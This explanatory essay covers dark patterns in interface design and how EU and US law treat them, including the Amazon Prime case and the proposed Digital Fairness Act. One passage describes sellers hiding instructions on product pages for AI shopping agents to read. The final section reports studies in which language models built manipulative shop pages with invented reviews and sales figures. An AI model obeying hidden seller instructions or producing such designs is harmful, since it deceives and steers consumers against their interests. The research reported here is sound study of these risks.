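Feedback should also help, if it is about the choice that the layout affects. An emergency doctor rarely learns how many of the tablets she prescribed went unused. *Experiences and Outcomes of Using e-Prescribing for Opioids*, a review of research on electronic prescribing, describes a study in which 58% of patients reported using half or less of the opioids they had been prescribed. A doctor who never gets this feedback could prescribe 20 tablets for years without learning that 10 would usually be enough.

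### When experts are easiest to steer

Layout can influence an expert most when the options seem nearly equal. Few doctors have a strong reason to prescribe 12 tablets instead of 15, or to prefer one of two similar anti-inflammatories. Each choice may matter little to the patient, but thousands of them can be worth a lot to a drug company whose product is the default. A layout can therefore be unfair even when it causes no obvious mistakes.

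A heavy workload probably makes this worse. In the NBER emails, the paper listed first gained 39% in views in long lists and about 30% in short ones. The gain was also larger during most of the year (37%) than in July and August (25%), when academics may be less busy. Both differences are in the expected direction but small enough to be due to chance.

Someone designing choices for experts can use these conditions to decide where to be careful. If one answer suits nearly everyone, as with 90-day statin prescriptions, a default saves work and prevents oversights. If the right answer depends on the patient, it is safer to leave the field blank, or to ask for the doctor's own figure before showing a suggested one.

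A hospital can test whether a preset is steering decisions by showing different presets to randomly chosen prescribers, as Montoy and colleagues did, provided that every preset is medically acceptable. If prescriptions for similar patients rise and fall with the preset, it is influencing the decision. How often experts override a preset isn't enough to show this, because a 2% override rate could mean that the preset is right 98% of the time or that prescribers aren't checking it.

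## Judging a design under European Union law

Suppose the newspaper also sells subscriptions in the European Union, on a page that preselects the annual plan and lets readers subscribe with one tap but cancel only by phone. Every sentence on the page is true. No single EU law covers every such page. The rules depend on who runs the page, who uses it and what decision they are making, so a layout that is illegal on a social network may be legal in an office.

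### Article 25 of the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA), which has applied in full since February 2024, contains the Union's most direct ban on dark patterns. Article 25 prohibits online platforms from designing, organising or operating their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise materially distorts or impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. Because the ban extends beyond deception, a page with no false statements can still be illegal. A regulator need not prove bad intentions, since the Act's preamble covers practices that distort decisions "on purpose or in effect".

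Article 25 also gives three examples of practices on which the European Commission, the Union's executive, may issue guidelines:

- giving some choices more prominence than others when asking for a decision
- asking people again for a choice they have already made, especially with pop-ups
- making it harder to leave a service than to join it

A platform can do all three truthfully. But the examples don't outlaw every difference in how choices are presented. An "Accept" button slightly larger than "Reject" breaks Article 25 only if it manipulates people or materially impairs their decisions. The Act sets no threshold for "materially", such as the doubling rule that Luguri and Strahilevitz proposed. A randomised comparison with a plainer page would be good evidence for or against a breach.

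Article 25 doesn't apply to the newspaper's page. The Act defines an online platform as a service that stores what its users post and makes it available to the public, as social networks, marketplaces and app stores do. A newspaper publishes its own articles. It may let readers comment, but the Act's preamble gives a newspaper's comment section as an example of a minor feature that doesn't make a website a platform. Small companies are also exempt, even if they run platforms.

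Article 25 also excludes practices covered by the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, the main European law on selling to consumers, or by the GDPR. A marketplace's lopsided checkout normally falls under the directive, and the way it asks for consent to use personal data falls under the GDPR. That leaves Article 25 mainly with designs that involve neither a sale nor personal data, such as the process for reporting an illegal post. The boundary is uncertain, because "covered" could mean either within the scope of the other two laws or prohibited by them.

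### What consumer law already prohibits

The newspaper therefore has to comply with the 2005 Unfair Commercial Practices Directive. Under the directive, a practice is misleading if it is likely to deceive the average consumer into a decision she would not otherwise have made, even when the information is factually correct. This includes true statements that imply something false, such as the "cancel anytime" claim for the membership that customers could cancel only by telephone.

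The directive also prohibits aggressive practices. A regulator deciding whether a practice is aggressive has to consider any onerous or disproportionate barriers to ending a contract, so it could challenge the newspaper's phone line today.

The preselected annual plan is harder to challenge. It deceives nobody who reads the page, and it would be a stretch to call a preselected button aggressive. The regulator would therefore have to use the directive's general test and show that the newspaper fell short of the care and good faith a trader owes its customers, and that the preselection was likely to materially distort the average reader's economic behaviour. The case would be easy if the newspaper had instead pre-ticked a box adding a paid print magazine, because the Consumer Rights Directive doesn't let a trader infer consent to extra payments from a pre-ticked box. A customer who paid for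 the magazine that way could get her money back.

Privacy law covers the newspaper's cookie banner, and regulators have already fined Google and Facebook over theirs.

### The cases against X and Meta

In December 2025 the Commission imposed its first fine under the DSA, €120 million on the social network X. It attributed €45 million of this to the blue "verified" badge. Users had learned to take the badge to mean that the company had checked who was behind an account, but X sold it to anyone without a meaningful check. The rest concerned X's advertising archive and researchers' access to data.

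The Commission treated the badge as deceptive design, but the problem was that it conveyed something false. An ordinary rule against lying would also prohibit it, if the rule covered symbols as well as sentences. The decision therefore offers little guidance on pages that convey nothing false.

In October 2025, the Commission issued preliminary findings against Meta over how users of Facebook and Instagram report illegal content, such as images of child abuse. The Commission said Meta appeared to impose unnecessary steps and extra demands on people reporting it, and to use dark patterns that could confuse or discourage them. The complaint about extra steps is based on layout alone. But preliminary findings are accusations that a company can answer. A separate article of the DSA also requires reporting tools to be easy to use, so the Commission could fault the extra steps under that article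 without deciding whether they are dark patterns.

The clearest case about layout is Dutch. The DSA requires the largest platforms to offer a feed that doesn't select posts by profiling users (analysing their personal data). Facebook and Instagram offered one, but they returned users to the profiled feed when they moved to another section or reopened the app. Meta had made no false claim, but Bits of Freedom, a digital rights organisation, sued. On 2 October 2025 the Amsterdam District Court held that this automatic return was a dark pattern under Article 25. It ordered Meta to preserve users' choices and to make the non-profiled feed directly and easily accessible.

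The Amsterdam Court of Appeal (2026) upheld the orders in March, but the ruling is provisional and only a limited endorsement of them. Meta had withdrawn its challenge to the finding that it had broken the DSA, saying it would contest the point in full proceedings, so the appeal was mainly about whether the matter was urgent and how large the penalties should be. Meta owed €100,000 for each day it failed to comply, and the court raised the maximum total from €5 million to €10 million.

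The court did decide one design question, which was whether users of Instagram's iPhone app would realise that a small arrow next to the words "For You" leads to the other feed. Bits of Freedom argued that many wouldn't. The court disagreed because such arrows commonly open menus, and said it didn't matter that Meta could have marked the menu in other ways. It relied on the symbol's usual meaning, not on a measurement of how many users found the other feed. An experiment like those on cookie banners, where moving an option to a second screen had a large effect, might have changed its answer.

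### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) to close the gap between these rules. It would replace the 2005 directive with a regulation that applies directly in all 27 member states. The proposal is not law, because the European Parliament and the Council still have to agree on a text and may change it. The rules would start to apply 12 months after the final version enters into force.

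Article 10 would extend the ban on dark patterns to every trader that deals with consumers through an online interface, including the newspaper. It borrows most of its wording from Article 25 of the DSA but drops the limit to platforms, as *The Digital Fairness Act* (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026) notes. Two differences in the wording matter to a reviewer. Article 10 would prohibit interfaces that are "likely" to deceive or manipulate consumers, so a regulator could act before anyone had measured the harm. It also refers to distorting consumers' "economic behaviour", where Article 25 refers to their free and informed decisions. The new wording is less narrow than it sounds, because the proposal would count continuing to use a service as an economic decision, according to *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues,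 2026).

An annex to the proposal lists ten dark patterns that would be unfair in all circumstances, so a regulator would not have to prove harm in each case. Mediafax's *Abonamente greu de anulat, reduceri false și notificări înșelătoare* lists them, based on a draft that Euronews obtained before publication. The published proposal also lists ten, and the examples law firms have quoted from it match the draft.

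| Blacklisted pattern | Could every statement on the page be true? |
|---|---|
| Making it disproportionately harder to cancel than to subscribe | Yes |
| Hiding prices or the terms of automatic renewal | Yes |
| Falsely suggesting that there is no alternative | No |
| Making false or unqualified claims about availability or popularity | Sometimes |
| Repeating low-stock warnings during checkout | Yes |
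| Preselecting options that add products or quantities | Yes |
| Presenting refusal as the wrong choice | Yes |
| Pressing people repeatedly to change a choice they have made | Yes |
| Using confusing double negatives | Yes |
| Sending fake notifications that someone has contacted the user | No |

At least seven of the ten don't require a false claim. The newspaper's phone line would fall under the first. The list also includes versions of the three patterns that worked best in the identity-theft experiments. The evidence on scarcity warnings is weaker, but shoppers lose little if a shop can't repeat the same warning at every step.

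The preselected annual plan is a borderline case because it selects a longer and more expensive version of the product the reader came for, rather than adding a product or increasing a quantity. Lewis Silkin's *European Commission Publishes Long-awaited Digital Fairness Act* (2026) describes this item more broadly, as default options that consumers have to reject, which might include the plan. Whether the plan is covered will depend on the final wording.

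Order effects and decoys are not on the list. Neither is leaving out good options, unless the page falsely suggests that nothing else exists. A regulator would have to challenge these designs under the general ban by showing that they were likely to manipulate readers or distort their behaviour. Under Article 34, courts and authorities could order a trader to disclose evidence of how it designed and operates an online practice, subject to protection for trade secrets. If the newspaper had tested the page with and without a decoy, the disclosed results would give the regulator the evidence it needs.

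Under other articles, the newspaper's free trial could become a paid contract only after a reminder and the consumer's express agreement, according to William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026). The newspaper could no longer treat silence as consent. Readers would also get a button labelled "terminate the contract here", which would make cancelling easier. For a contract longer than six months, the seller would have to send a reminder between a month and 14 days before renewal, according to techUK's *The Digital Fairness Act*.

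A company could technically comply with each rule but defeat its purpose through the layout. The newspaper might provide the required button but bury it four menus deep, or follow it with six pages of offers. Article 29 would prohibit any conduct that undermines the new digital rules, explicitly including interface design. A reviewer would therefore have to follow the whole route to cancellation, not just check that the button exists.

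According to Jones Day's *European Commission Proposes Digital Fairness Act To Update EU Consumer Protection Law* (2026), the Commission could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, but only if the infringement harmed consumers in at least two-thirds of the member states, with two-thirds of the Union's population. Small and medium-sized businesses would be exempt from enforcement by the Commission. National authorities would handle all other cases, and in coordinated cross-border cases their maximum fines would have to be at least 4% of turnover in the countries concerned.

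### Disputes over the proposal

techUK, which represents British technology companies, calls the definition in Article 10 "somewhat vague". A designer who reads only the general ban can't tell how much larger one button may be than another. The blacklist reduces this uncertainty for ten patterns, but a law made only of such a list would be easy to evade, since a company could invent an eleventh. The proposal would let the Commission add patterns without new legislation. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog expects a dispute over that power, because under the Union's treaties only the legislature can decide the essential elements of a law, and a new outright ban may be one.

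Sibony and colleagues take the opposite view and want the power extended. It would let the Commission update only the digital part of the blacklist, although the proposal also covers offline selling. They think the proposal's title is misleading for the same reason.

In a paper of 14 October, Germany's government questioned whether the Union needs a new law and argued for amending the existing directives instead, according to Infobae's *Unión Europea quiere que los usuarios puedan apagar la reproducción automática* (2026). Amendments would disturb settled law less, but each of the 27 member states would again have to write them into national law. The Commission also couldn't enforce them itself, because it can enforce only rules that apply directly.

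The Commission estimates that the new rules would bring benefits of €13.7 billion a year, including the value of time saved, against recurring costs to business of €678 million. Even if the benefits were a tenth of that, they would still be about twice the recurring costs. The recurring costs exclude the one-off expense of redesigning websites, and EU Internet Law & Policy Blog considers 12 months a short time for that work.

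Consumer groups broadly support the proposal. Finance Watch, which campaigns on financial regulation, told AFP that the rules on dark patterns go in the right direction but do too little for customers of financial services, according to TechCentral.ie's *EU to make addictive app features easier to switch off*. Euroconsumers said that strong rules matter only if someone enforces them. The Dutch case gives some support to that concern, because a private organisation had to sue Meta to make it preserve its users' choice of feed.

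### AI agents that buy for consumers

The proposal would also regulate AI agents that conclude contracts for consumers. Suppose a reader asks an agent to find her a news subscription and sign up for it. Under Article 26, the agent's provider would have to ask her, when she first used it, to pick one of three levels of confirmation:

- She confirms every contract the agent proposes.
- She confirms only certain contracts, according to criteria she sets, such as a maximum price.
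- The agent concludes contracts without asking her.

She could change her choice at any time. Whenever the agent needed her confirmation, it would first have to show her key information, including the price and the seller. The rule would apply to independent agents and to a shop's own assistant, but not to financial services. CIOtrends' *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act* reports that the law firm Bristows thinks the rule could also cover simple shopping tools that follow fixed rules.

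A stricter rule applies if someone other than the reader is paying the agent's provider to influence the purchase. If the newspaper paid the provider €5 for proposing its annual plan, the agent would have to disclose the payment and get the reader's confirmation, even if she had chosen the third level. The same would apply if the provider had any other conflict of interest involving the seller. William Fry notes that an agent funded by its users' subscriptions could therefore buy on its own, while one funded by commissions would have to ask for confirmation each time.

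This gives providers a reason to avoid conflicts, since people who want an agent to shop for them may not want to approve every purchase. It is less clear how well confirmation would protect the people asked for it, because neither the confirmation step nor the data notice in Bogliacino and colleagues' experiment reliably helped. A payment disclosure is more relevant to the choice than either, but users asked to confirm ten times a day might start agreeing without reading.

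Disclosure also wouldn't show the reader what the agent left out. She might learn that the newspaper had paid €5 but not that a better paper cost half as much. Article 10 could apply if the provider's confirmation page manipulated her, but a regulator would again have to rely on the general ban.

Lawyers have also found gaps in the proposal. CIOtrends reports that Bristows is unsure whether a commission due only after a completed sale counts as a payment for "proposing" a contract. If it doesn't, and it creates no conflict of interest, the rule would not cover a common way of funding shopping services. William Fry asks whether a shop's own assistant always has a conflict of interest when it recommends the shop's products. If so, the assistant could never buy them without asking. The proposal also leaves it to national law to determine who pays when an agent misunderstands an instruction.

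Another gap arises when sellers target the AI agent instead of its user. A shop's product page could include instructions that an agent can read but people can't see. Article 10 protects consumers from manipulation, so it may apply only if the agent's decision counts as the consumer's own. If decoys and defaults can also influence agents, the same uncertainty would extend to layouts without hidden instructions.

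### Employees who oversee AI agents

European consumer law protects people acting outside their trade, business or profession. Someone who approves an AI agent's proposals at work is not a consumer, even if she knows very little about the agent and the screen strongly favors one choice.

Suppose the charity uses an AI agent to find its conference venue, and the agent's provider earns a commission from the hotel. The approval screen shows the hotel above a large "Approve" button and puts the university behind a small link. If the director were booking a venue for her own wedding, Article 26 of the proposed Digital Fairness Act would require the provider to disclose the commission and get her confirmation, and Article 10 would cover the layout. Because she is booking for the charity, neither article would apply. Legal 500's *Dark Patterns, Free Trials And Cancel Buttons* (2026) confirms that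 the proposal doesn't cover companies that sell only to other businesses.

The laws already in force don't fill the gap. The 2005 directive also protects only consumers. The DSA protects business users of online platforms, but an approval screen inside an organisation's software publishes nothing, so it isn't part of a platform. The GDPR protects the director's personal data but has no rule on how she should choose a venue. A separate directive protects businesses against misleading advertising, but it does little against a truthful screen.

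Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act, the Union's general law on artificial intelligence, has prohibited AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, including that of employees. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads her to a decision she would not otherwise have made, and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to her or someone else.

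The requirement of significant harm excludes most dark patterns from the Article 5 ban. An unwanted subscription or a second-best venue is unlikely to qualify. If an AI agent manipulated a factory manager into skipping a safety check and a worker was injured, the harm would be serious enough, and it wouldn't matter that the manager was at work or that someone else got hurt. Article 5 covers techniques with either the objective or the effect of distorting behaviour, so the company need not have intended the distortion. But the manipulation must be "purposeful", and it is hard to say whose purpose counts if a model learned the technique in training and nobody asked for it.

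Article 14 of the AI Act, the provision most directly concerned with overseers, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard, override or stop it. She must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations. The organisation using the system must assign oversight to someone with the necessary competence, training and authority.

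These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law postponed them. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that the Act classes as high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment or credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

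Article 14 will also leave out many AI agents, such as one the charity's director uses to book a venue. An agent that ranks job applicants will normally be high-risk, so the director will have to be able to override its ranking. But Article 14 doesn't require that rejecting a recommendation take as few clicks as approving it. A screen that made rejection very laborious would be hard to reconcile with the duty to let her override the system, but a larger "Approve" button or a well-placed default might be allowed.

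## Judging a design under United States law

No US federal law bans dark patterns by name. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, challenges them under section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices, and under a narrower law on automatically renewing subscriptions. States have added their own rules, and California's resemble the European ones.

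### Deception and unfairness

A practice breaks section 5 if it is deceptive or unfair. It is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something material, meaning something likely to affect their choice. The FTC needn't prove that the company meant to mislead anyone, or that any sentence was false. It judges the overall impression, so it could challenge the "cancel anytime" membership that customers could cancel only by telephone. Layout can also deceive, for instance if the price appears in pale type where a reasonable reader would miss it.

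The deception test can't reach a design that misleads nobody, such as the phone line that savagex.com described to customers before they joined. The unfairness test can, because it doesn't depend on what customers believe. A practice is unfair if it meets three conditions:

- It causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers.
- Consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury.
- Benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh the injury.

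The FTC has to establish all three, which makes unfairness harder to prove. Suppose 10,000 subscribers give up on the newspaper's phone line and each pay $10 a month for two more months. Together they lose $200,000, which may well count as a substantial injury, since small losses to many people can add up to one. The newspaper would reply that they could have stayed on the line, and that some callers were glad to hear about a cheaper plan. To answer that, the FTC would need evidence such as waiting times and the number of abandoned calls.

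The preselected annual plan would be harder to challenge. Courts ask whether consumers had reason to expect the harm and a way to avoid it, and a reader who sees the plan can pick another one. Order effects and decoys raise the same difficulty. A randomised experiment could show that a layout sold more annual plans, but it wouldn't show that buyers had no reasonable way to avoid them. The case would be stronger if most people in the experiment never found the other options.

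The FTC used the unfairness test against Epic Games, which makes the video game *Fortnite*. In December 2022 it alleged that a confusing button layout led players to buy virtual items with a single press, for example while trying to preview an item or wake the game from sleep mode. A player can hardly avoid a charge when she doesn't know she is buying anything, so the second condition was easier to meet than it would be for the newspaper's annual plan. Epic agreed to pay $245 million in refunds, and no court ruled on whether the layout was unfair.

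The Supreme Court has limited the FTC's power to win money in court under section 5 alone, though companies can still agree to pay. Mondaq's *FTC Seeks Comment On Updates To Negative Option Marketing Rule* (2026) also notes this limit.

### The federal law on online subscriptions

The Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act (ROSCA) of 2010 makes cases about online subscriptions easier. It applies when a seller treats a customer's silence as acceptance, which American lawyers call a negative option. As the US District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order* (2025) in the Amazon case explains, the seller must do three things:

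- disclose all material terms clearly and conspicuously before obtaining the customer's billing information
- get her express informed consent before charging her
- give her a simple way to stop recurring charges

The FTC can seek refunds and civil penalties for violations, and it doesn't have to prove that consumers couldn't avoid the harm. The newspaper's automatic renewal is a negative option. It can be legal if the newspaper stated the price and renewal terms before the reader entered her card number, and if she agreed to them. The phone line may violate the third requirement.

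ROSCA doesn't prohibit preselecting the annual plan. In its case against the software company Adobe, the government alleged that Adobe preselected an annual plan billed monthly and obscured the fee for leaving early, which was half of the remaining payments. The government brought claims over disclosure, consent and cancellation, but did not claim that preselection was illegal in itself. In May 2025 a federal court in California let the case proceed and held that subscriptions that renew by default fall under ROSCA.

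### What the FTC alleged against Amazon

Amazon Prime is a membership that costs $139 a year or $14.99 a month and includes faster delivery and video streaming. In its *Amended Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, Monetary Relief* (2023), the FTC alleged that Amazon knowingly enrolled millions of people without their consent and obstructed those who tried to cancel.

According to the court's order, shoppers who weren't members typically saw several offers to join Prime while paying for something else. On one page, clicking an orange button that read "Get FREE Same-Day Delivery" enrolled the shopper. She remained a member even if she then abandoned her purchase. To continue without joining, she had to click a link that read "No thanks, I do not want FREE delivery". The wording varied over time. Amazon charged members immediately or after a free trial, using the card they had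 entered on an earlier page or saved on a previous visit.

Delivery was free for members, but the button's label didn't mention joining. Amazon came closer to making a false claim by telling some shoppers that they would "save" by joining even when their order already qualified for free delivery.

Members who wanted to cancel online had to confirm their decision on three pages, a process Amazon called "Iliad" internally. The FTC took the name as a reference to Homer's epic about a long and arduous war. Amazon tried to persuade members to stay on the first page and offered other payment plans on the second, and members could end the membership on the third. The button on the first page read "Cancel My Benefits" but only led to the second. After the European Commission raised concerns, Amazon relabelled it "Continue to Cancel" in 2021, but American members didn't get the new label until October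 2022. Amazon cut the process to two pages in March 2023, three months before the FTC sued.

Vice's *FTC Sues Amazon Over Tricking Users Into Signing Up for Prime* reports that the FTC counted four pages, six clicks and 15 options on the original cancellation route, compared with one or two clicks to join. It also cites an Insider report, based on internal documents, that cancellations fell by 14% after Amazon introduced Iliad.

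Both sides had evidence about what customers understood. One internal document said "customers sign up without knowing they did", and another called unintended enrolment "an unspoken cancer". Several employees testified that few customers had joined by accident. The FTC also had data showing that many people who entered Iliad without completing it used no Prime benefits for the next 90 days, which suggests they hadn't decided to stay for the benefits. Amazon presented research in which consumers could find, understand and complete the process.

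### The ruling before trial

On 17 September 2025, Judge John Chun decided which questions needed a jury.

| Question | FTC's position | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Does ROSCA apply to Prime? | Yes | Yes |
| Did Amazon obtain billing information before disclosing the terms? | Yes | Yes, in violation of ROSCA |
| Did it disclose the terms clearly and conspicuously? | No | For the jury |
| Did it get express informed consent? | No | For the jury |
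| Did it offer a simple way to cancel? | No | For the jury |

Amazon argued that ROSCA didn't apply because members accept the offer once, by clicking a button. Chun disagreed because Prime's terms let Amazon keep charging members until they cancel, so Amazon treats their silence as continued acceptance.

He found that Amazon violated the law because its checkout asked for a payment method one page before it disclosed Prime's terms. Amazon said that it got permission to use the card for Prime when it disclosed the terms, but the law requires disclosure before the company obtains the billing information.

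On cancellation, Chun adopted Amazon's definition of "simple" as "readily understood or performed". Amazon also let members cancel by phone, email or online chat. But few members used these methods, and Chun said a jury could find that they weren't simple because a reasonable consumer wouldn't have known about them. A reviewer shouldn't give a company much credit for an easy cancellation method that customers don't know about.

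Chun also held that two executives, Neil Lindsay and Jamil Ghani, would be personally liable for any violations the FTC proved against Amazon. He left the liability of a third, Russell Grandinetti, to the jury.

### The settlement

The trial began on 22 September, and the parties settled on its fourth day, according to Goodwin's *FTC Settles with Amazon Over Enrollment and Cancellation Processes for Prime Memberships* (2025). Amazon agreed to pay a $1 billion civil penalty and put $1.5 billion into a refund fund, and the two executives paid nothing.

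The jury therefore never decided whether the enrolment screens or Iliad were illegal. In the *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Relief, Civil Penalty Judgment* (US District Court for the Western District of Washington, 2025), the defendants neither admitted nor denied the allegations. *Amazon to pay $2.5 billion, one of the largest FTC settlements* (Smith, 2025) quotes Amazon's statement that it and its executives had "always followed the law". The FTC announced its chairman's view, not a court's finding, that the evidence had shown "sophisticated subscription traps".

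The refund scheme treats low use as a sign that someone didn't want Prime. People qualified for an automatic refund if they had joined through one of the disputed screens between June 2019 and June 2025 and used no more than three Prime benefits in any 12 months. People who had used up to ten could file a claim if they had joined unintentionally or tried and failed to cancel. The FTC estimated that 35 million people were affected. The maximum payment was $51, less than the price of four months at $14.99 a month, though the FTC described the refunds as full relief. Amazon must pay out at least $1 billion and can keep whatever remains in the fund after that.

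For ten years, Amazon must also follow rules on how it presents Prime:

- It must provide a clear option or button to decline, which can't say "no thanks, I don't want free shipping".
- The button for joining must mention Prime, as "Join Prime" does.
- Sign-up pages must state the price and say that the membership renews.
- Members must be able to cancel through the medium they used to join, and cancelling must not be difficult, costly, confusing or time-consuming.

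The order doesn't require the decline button to be as large or bright as the one for joining, and it sets no maximum number of clicks for cancelling. It may also have changed little. Amazon said the terms largely matched the process it already used, according to The Epoch Times' *Amazon to Pay $2.5 Billion to Settle FTC Claims*. The FTC had complained that even the revised process took five clicks on a computer and six on a phone, MediaPost's *Amazon Used Dark Patterns* reports.

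### The "click to cancel" rule

In October 2024 the FTC adopted a rule that would have made these duties more specific for nearly all subscriptions. Sellers would have had to let customers cancel as easily as they had signed up, and through the same medium. The newspaper's phone line would clearly have broken the rule. The federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit struck the rule down on 8 July 2025, days before its main requirements were due to take effect.

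The Eighth Circuit vacated the FTC's Negative Option Rule on procedural grounds. When a rule will affect the economy by more than $100 million a year, the FTC must publish a preliminary analysis of its costs, benefits and alternatives. The agency had expected the rule to cost less than that, and when an administrative law judge found that it would cost more, the FTC still finished the rule without that analysis, according to DLA Piper (2025). The court held that this had deprived businesses of the chance to comment on the alternatives and the FTC's reasoning, as Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Eighth Circuit Vacates FTC's Negative Option Rule for Procedural Violations* (2025) explains. The judges did not decide whether the rule was too broad, and said that they "certainly do not endorse" unfair and deceptive subscription practices.

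The FTC did not appeal. In March 2026 it restarted the rulemaking with a notice that asked the public for evidence but contained no draft rule. Regulatory Oversight's *FTC Revives Negative Option Rulemaking* (2026) notes that the FTC also asked whether it needed a new rule. The agency reported that complaints about such subscriptions had risen from at least 33 a day in late 2020 to more than 90 a day in 2025, according to Kelley Drye's *FTC Relaunches Negative Option Rulemaking With New Questions, New Branding* (2026).

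Comments closed on 13 April. The FTC would next have to propose a text and take another round of comments. It does not appear to have published a draft by late 2026, but it can still enforce ROSCA and section 5.

### California's rule of symmetry

State and city laws fill part of the gap. More than 30 states have laws on automatic renewal (Mondaq, *FTC's Negative Option Rule Revived*, 2026), and New York City announced its own click-to-cancel rules in July 2026 (Bode, *click to cancel*, 2026). California requires companies to let people who subscribed online cancel online, so the newspaper can't make those subscribers call to cancel.

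California's privacy law also defines dark patterns, as interfaces whose design has "the substantial effect of subverting or impairing user autonomy, decisionmaking, or choice". If a company uses one to get someone's agreement to the use of her personal data, the agreement doesn't count as consent. The company's intentions are relevant but not decisive. A design can be a dark pattern even if the company didn't intend the effect, if it learned of the effect and left the design in place. A newspaper that adopts a confusing form because the form won an A/B test therefore can't rely on having meant no harm.

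The state's regulations also require symmetry in choice, which means the path to a more privacy-protective option must not be longer, harder or more time-consuming than the path to a less protective one. A banner that offers "Accept All" and "Preferences" fails, but one that offers "Accept All" and "Decline All" can pass. The newspaper's cookie banner, with its "Manage options" link, would fail if it asked Californians for consent.

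This rule is easy to apply. In March 2025 the carmaker Honda agreed to pay California's privacy agency $632,500 over several alleged violations. One involved a cookie tool that took two steps to turn advertising cookies off but only one to turn them back on.

### Broad bans or narrow ones

As in Europe, businesses object that they can't tell in advance what a broad ban prohibits. If the newspaper offers half price to a reader who is trying to cancel, a regulator might consider the offer useful information or an obstacle to cancelling. A cautious newspaper might drop the offer, although some readers would have welcomed it.

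Amazon made this argument in constitutional terms, saying that ROSCA was too vague and that the FTC was using it against truthful commercial speech. Chun rejected the vagueness claim because a law regulating business is too vague only if it provides no real standard at all. He also refused to rule for Amazon on the speech claim.

A law can meet that test and still give designers little help. Court rulings could clarify its meaning. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told Congress in 2025 that winning judgments protects consumers more than spending years on a rule, according to Mondaq's *FTC Reopens Negative Option Marketing Rulemaking* (2026). But the Amazon and Epic cases ended in settlements, so other companies still don't know whether a court would have found those designs illegal.

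Supporters of broad bans reply that companies can design around narrow ones. ROSCA's timing requirement was precise enough for Chun to apply without a jury, but Amazon could have met it by asking shoppers to confirm their saved card after showing them the terms, and still kept the same orange button and the same link for declining. The European Union's proposed ban on undermining its digital rules is meant to prevent this kind of technical compliance.

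Narrow rules also become outdated without anyone trying to evade them. The FTC's original rule on negative options, from 1973, covers product-of-the-month clubs that ship an item unless the customer refuses it in time. The FTC says the rule doesn't cover most modern subscriptions.

California's symmetry rule avoids much of this problem. A designer can check compliance by counting steps, and a company can't get around the rule by adding a new kind of obstacle to the protective path. The same approach works for joining and cancelling, but less well for the newspaper's annual and monthly plans, because neither is obviously the one to protect. It also wouldn't cover a decoy.

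Regulators therefore still need a broad ban for designs they can't judge by counting steps. They could limit its chilling effect by acting only where an experiment shows a large change in what people choose. Luguri and Strahilevitz's doubling rule would give designers a number to test against. The newspaper could also defend its half-price offer by showing that readers who accepted it kept reading the paper. The Amazon settlement similarly identified people who hadn't wanted Prime by how little they used it.

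## When a language model writes the interface

The newspaper can now ask a language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, to write its subscription page. A manager describes what the page should do, and the model returns working code. If the code contains a dark pattern she never asked for, her good intentions will be a weak defence under most of the European and American rules.

### Twenty pages for a shoe shop

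In *Create a Fear of Missing Out*, Krauß, McGill and colleagues (2024) had 20 people with some programming knowledge use ChatGPT to build a page for a fictional shoe shop. Half asked for a product catalogue and half for a checkout with a newsletter sign-up. Each then asked for two revisions that would sell more of the shop's own shoe or get more sign-ups. The researchers wanted ChatGPT to make the design decisions, so they excluded anyone who mentioned a design element such as a button, told ChatGPT to enlarge or remove something, or used words like "force".

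Six of the 20 first versions contained a dark pattern. After two revisions all 20 did, with an average of five patterns per page and a maximum of nine. Discounts, visually prominent products, testimonials and limited-time offers were the most common patterns. ChatGPT had invented the reviews and sales figures, so a shop that published them would be making false claims. Other changes needed no false claim, such as pre-ticking the newsletter box on some pages and making competing shoes smaller and less prominent on one.

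ChatGPT gave a mild caution in one of the 20 conversations. When it suggested pre-ticking the newsletter box, it added that the shop should handle this carefully "to avoid negative reactions". Three other conversations contained faint hints, such as advice to replace an invented review with real feedback, and the other 16 contained no warning. Seventeen participants were satisfied with their pages, and only four objected to them on moral grounds.

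The finding that all 20 pages had a dark pattern depends partly on a broad definition. Krauß and colleagues counted discounts as dark patterns, as well as placing the shop's own shoe first, although some shoe has to come first. They also didn't request two revisions without a sales goal for comparison, so some of the increase may have come simply from adding material to the page.

The number of dark patterns also varied by model. When the researchers gave five participants' prompts to two other models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced 22 patterns across the five pages and Gemini 1.5 Flash produced five, compared with 30 for ChatGPT. One of the Gemini pages had none.

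### A thousand shop components

In *Deception at Scale*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test without human participants. They asked four models for 15 parts of an online shop, such as a search panel, a shopping cart and a form for cancelling a membership. Each model produced each part six times under each of three sets of instructions, which gave 1,080 components. Interaction designers then labelled the components, and a pattern counted only if at least two designers agreed.

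At least one dark pattern appeared in 55.8% of the components, and two or more in 30.6%. DeepSeek-V3 had the lowest rate (46.3%), followed by GPT-4.1 (55.9%), Grok 3 Beta (60.4%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (60.7%).

With no instruction about whose interests to favour, the rate was 52.5%. It rose to 68.3% when the researchers added nine business goals, such as maximising revenue and minimising abandoned carts. Seven rules meant to represent the user's interest lowered it to 46.7%, but the drop was not statistically significant. Those rules were about usability, such as making functions visible and tasks efficient. None required the model to make refusing as easy as accepting, and a page that is easy to use can still steer people towards the annual plan.

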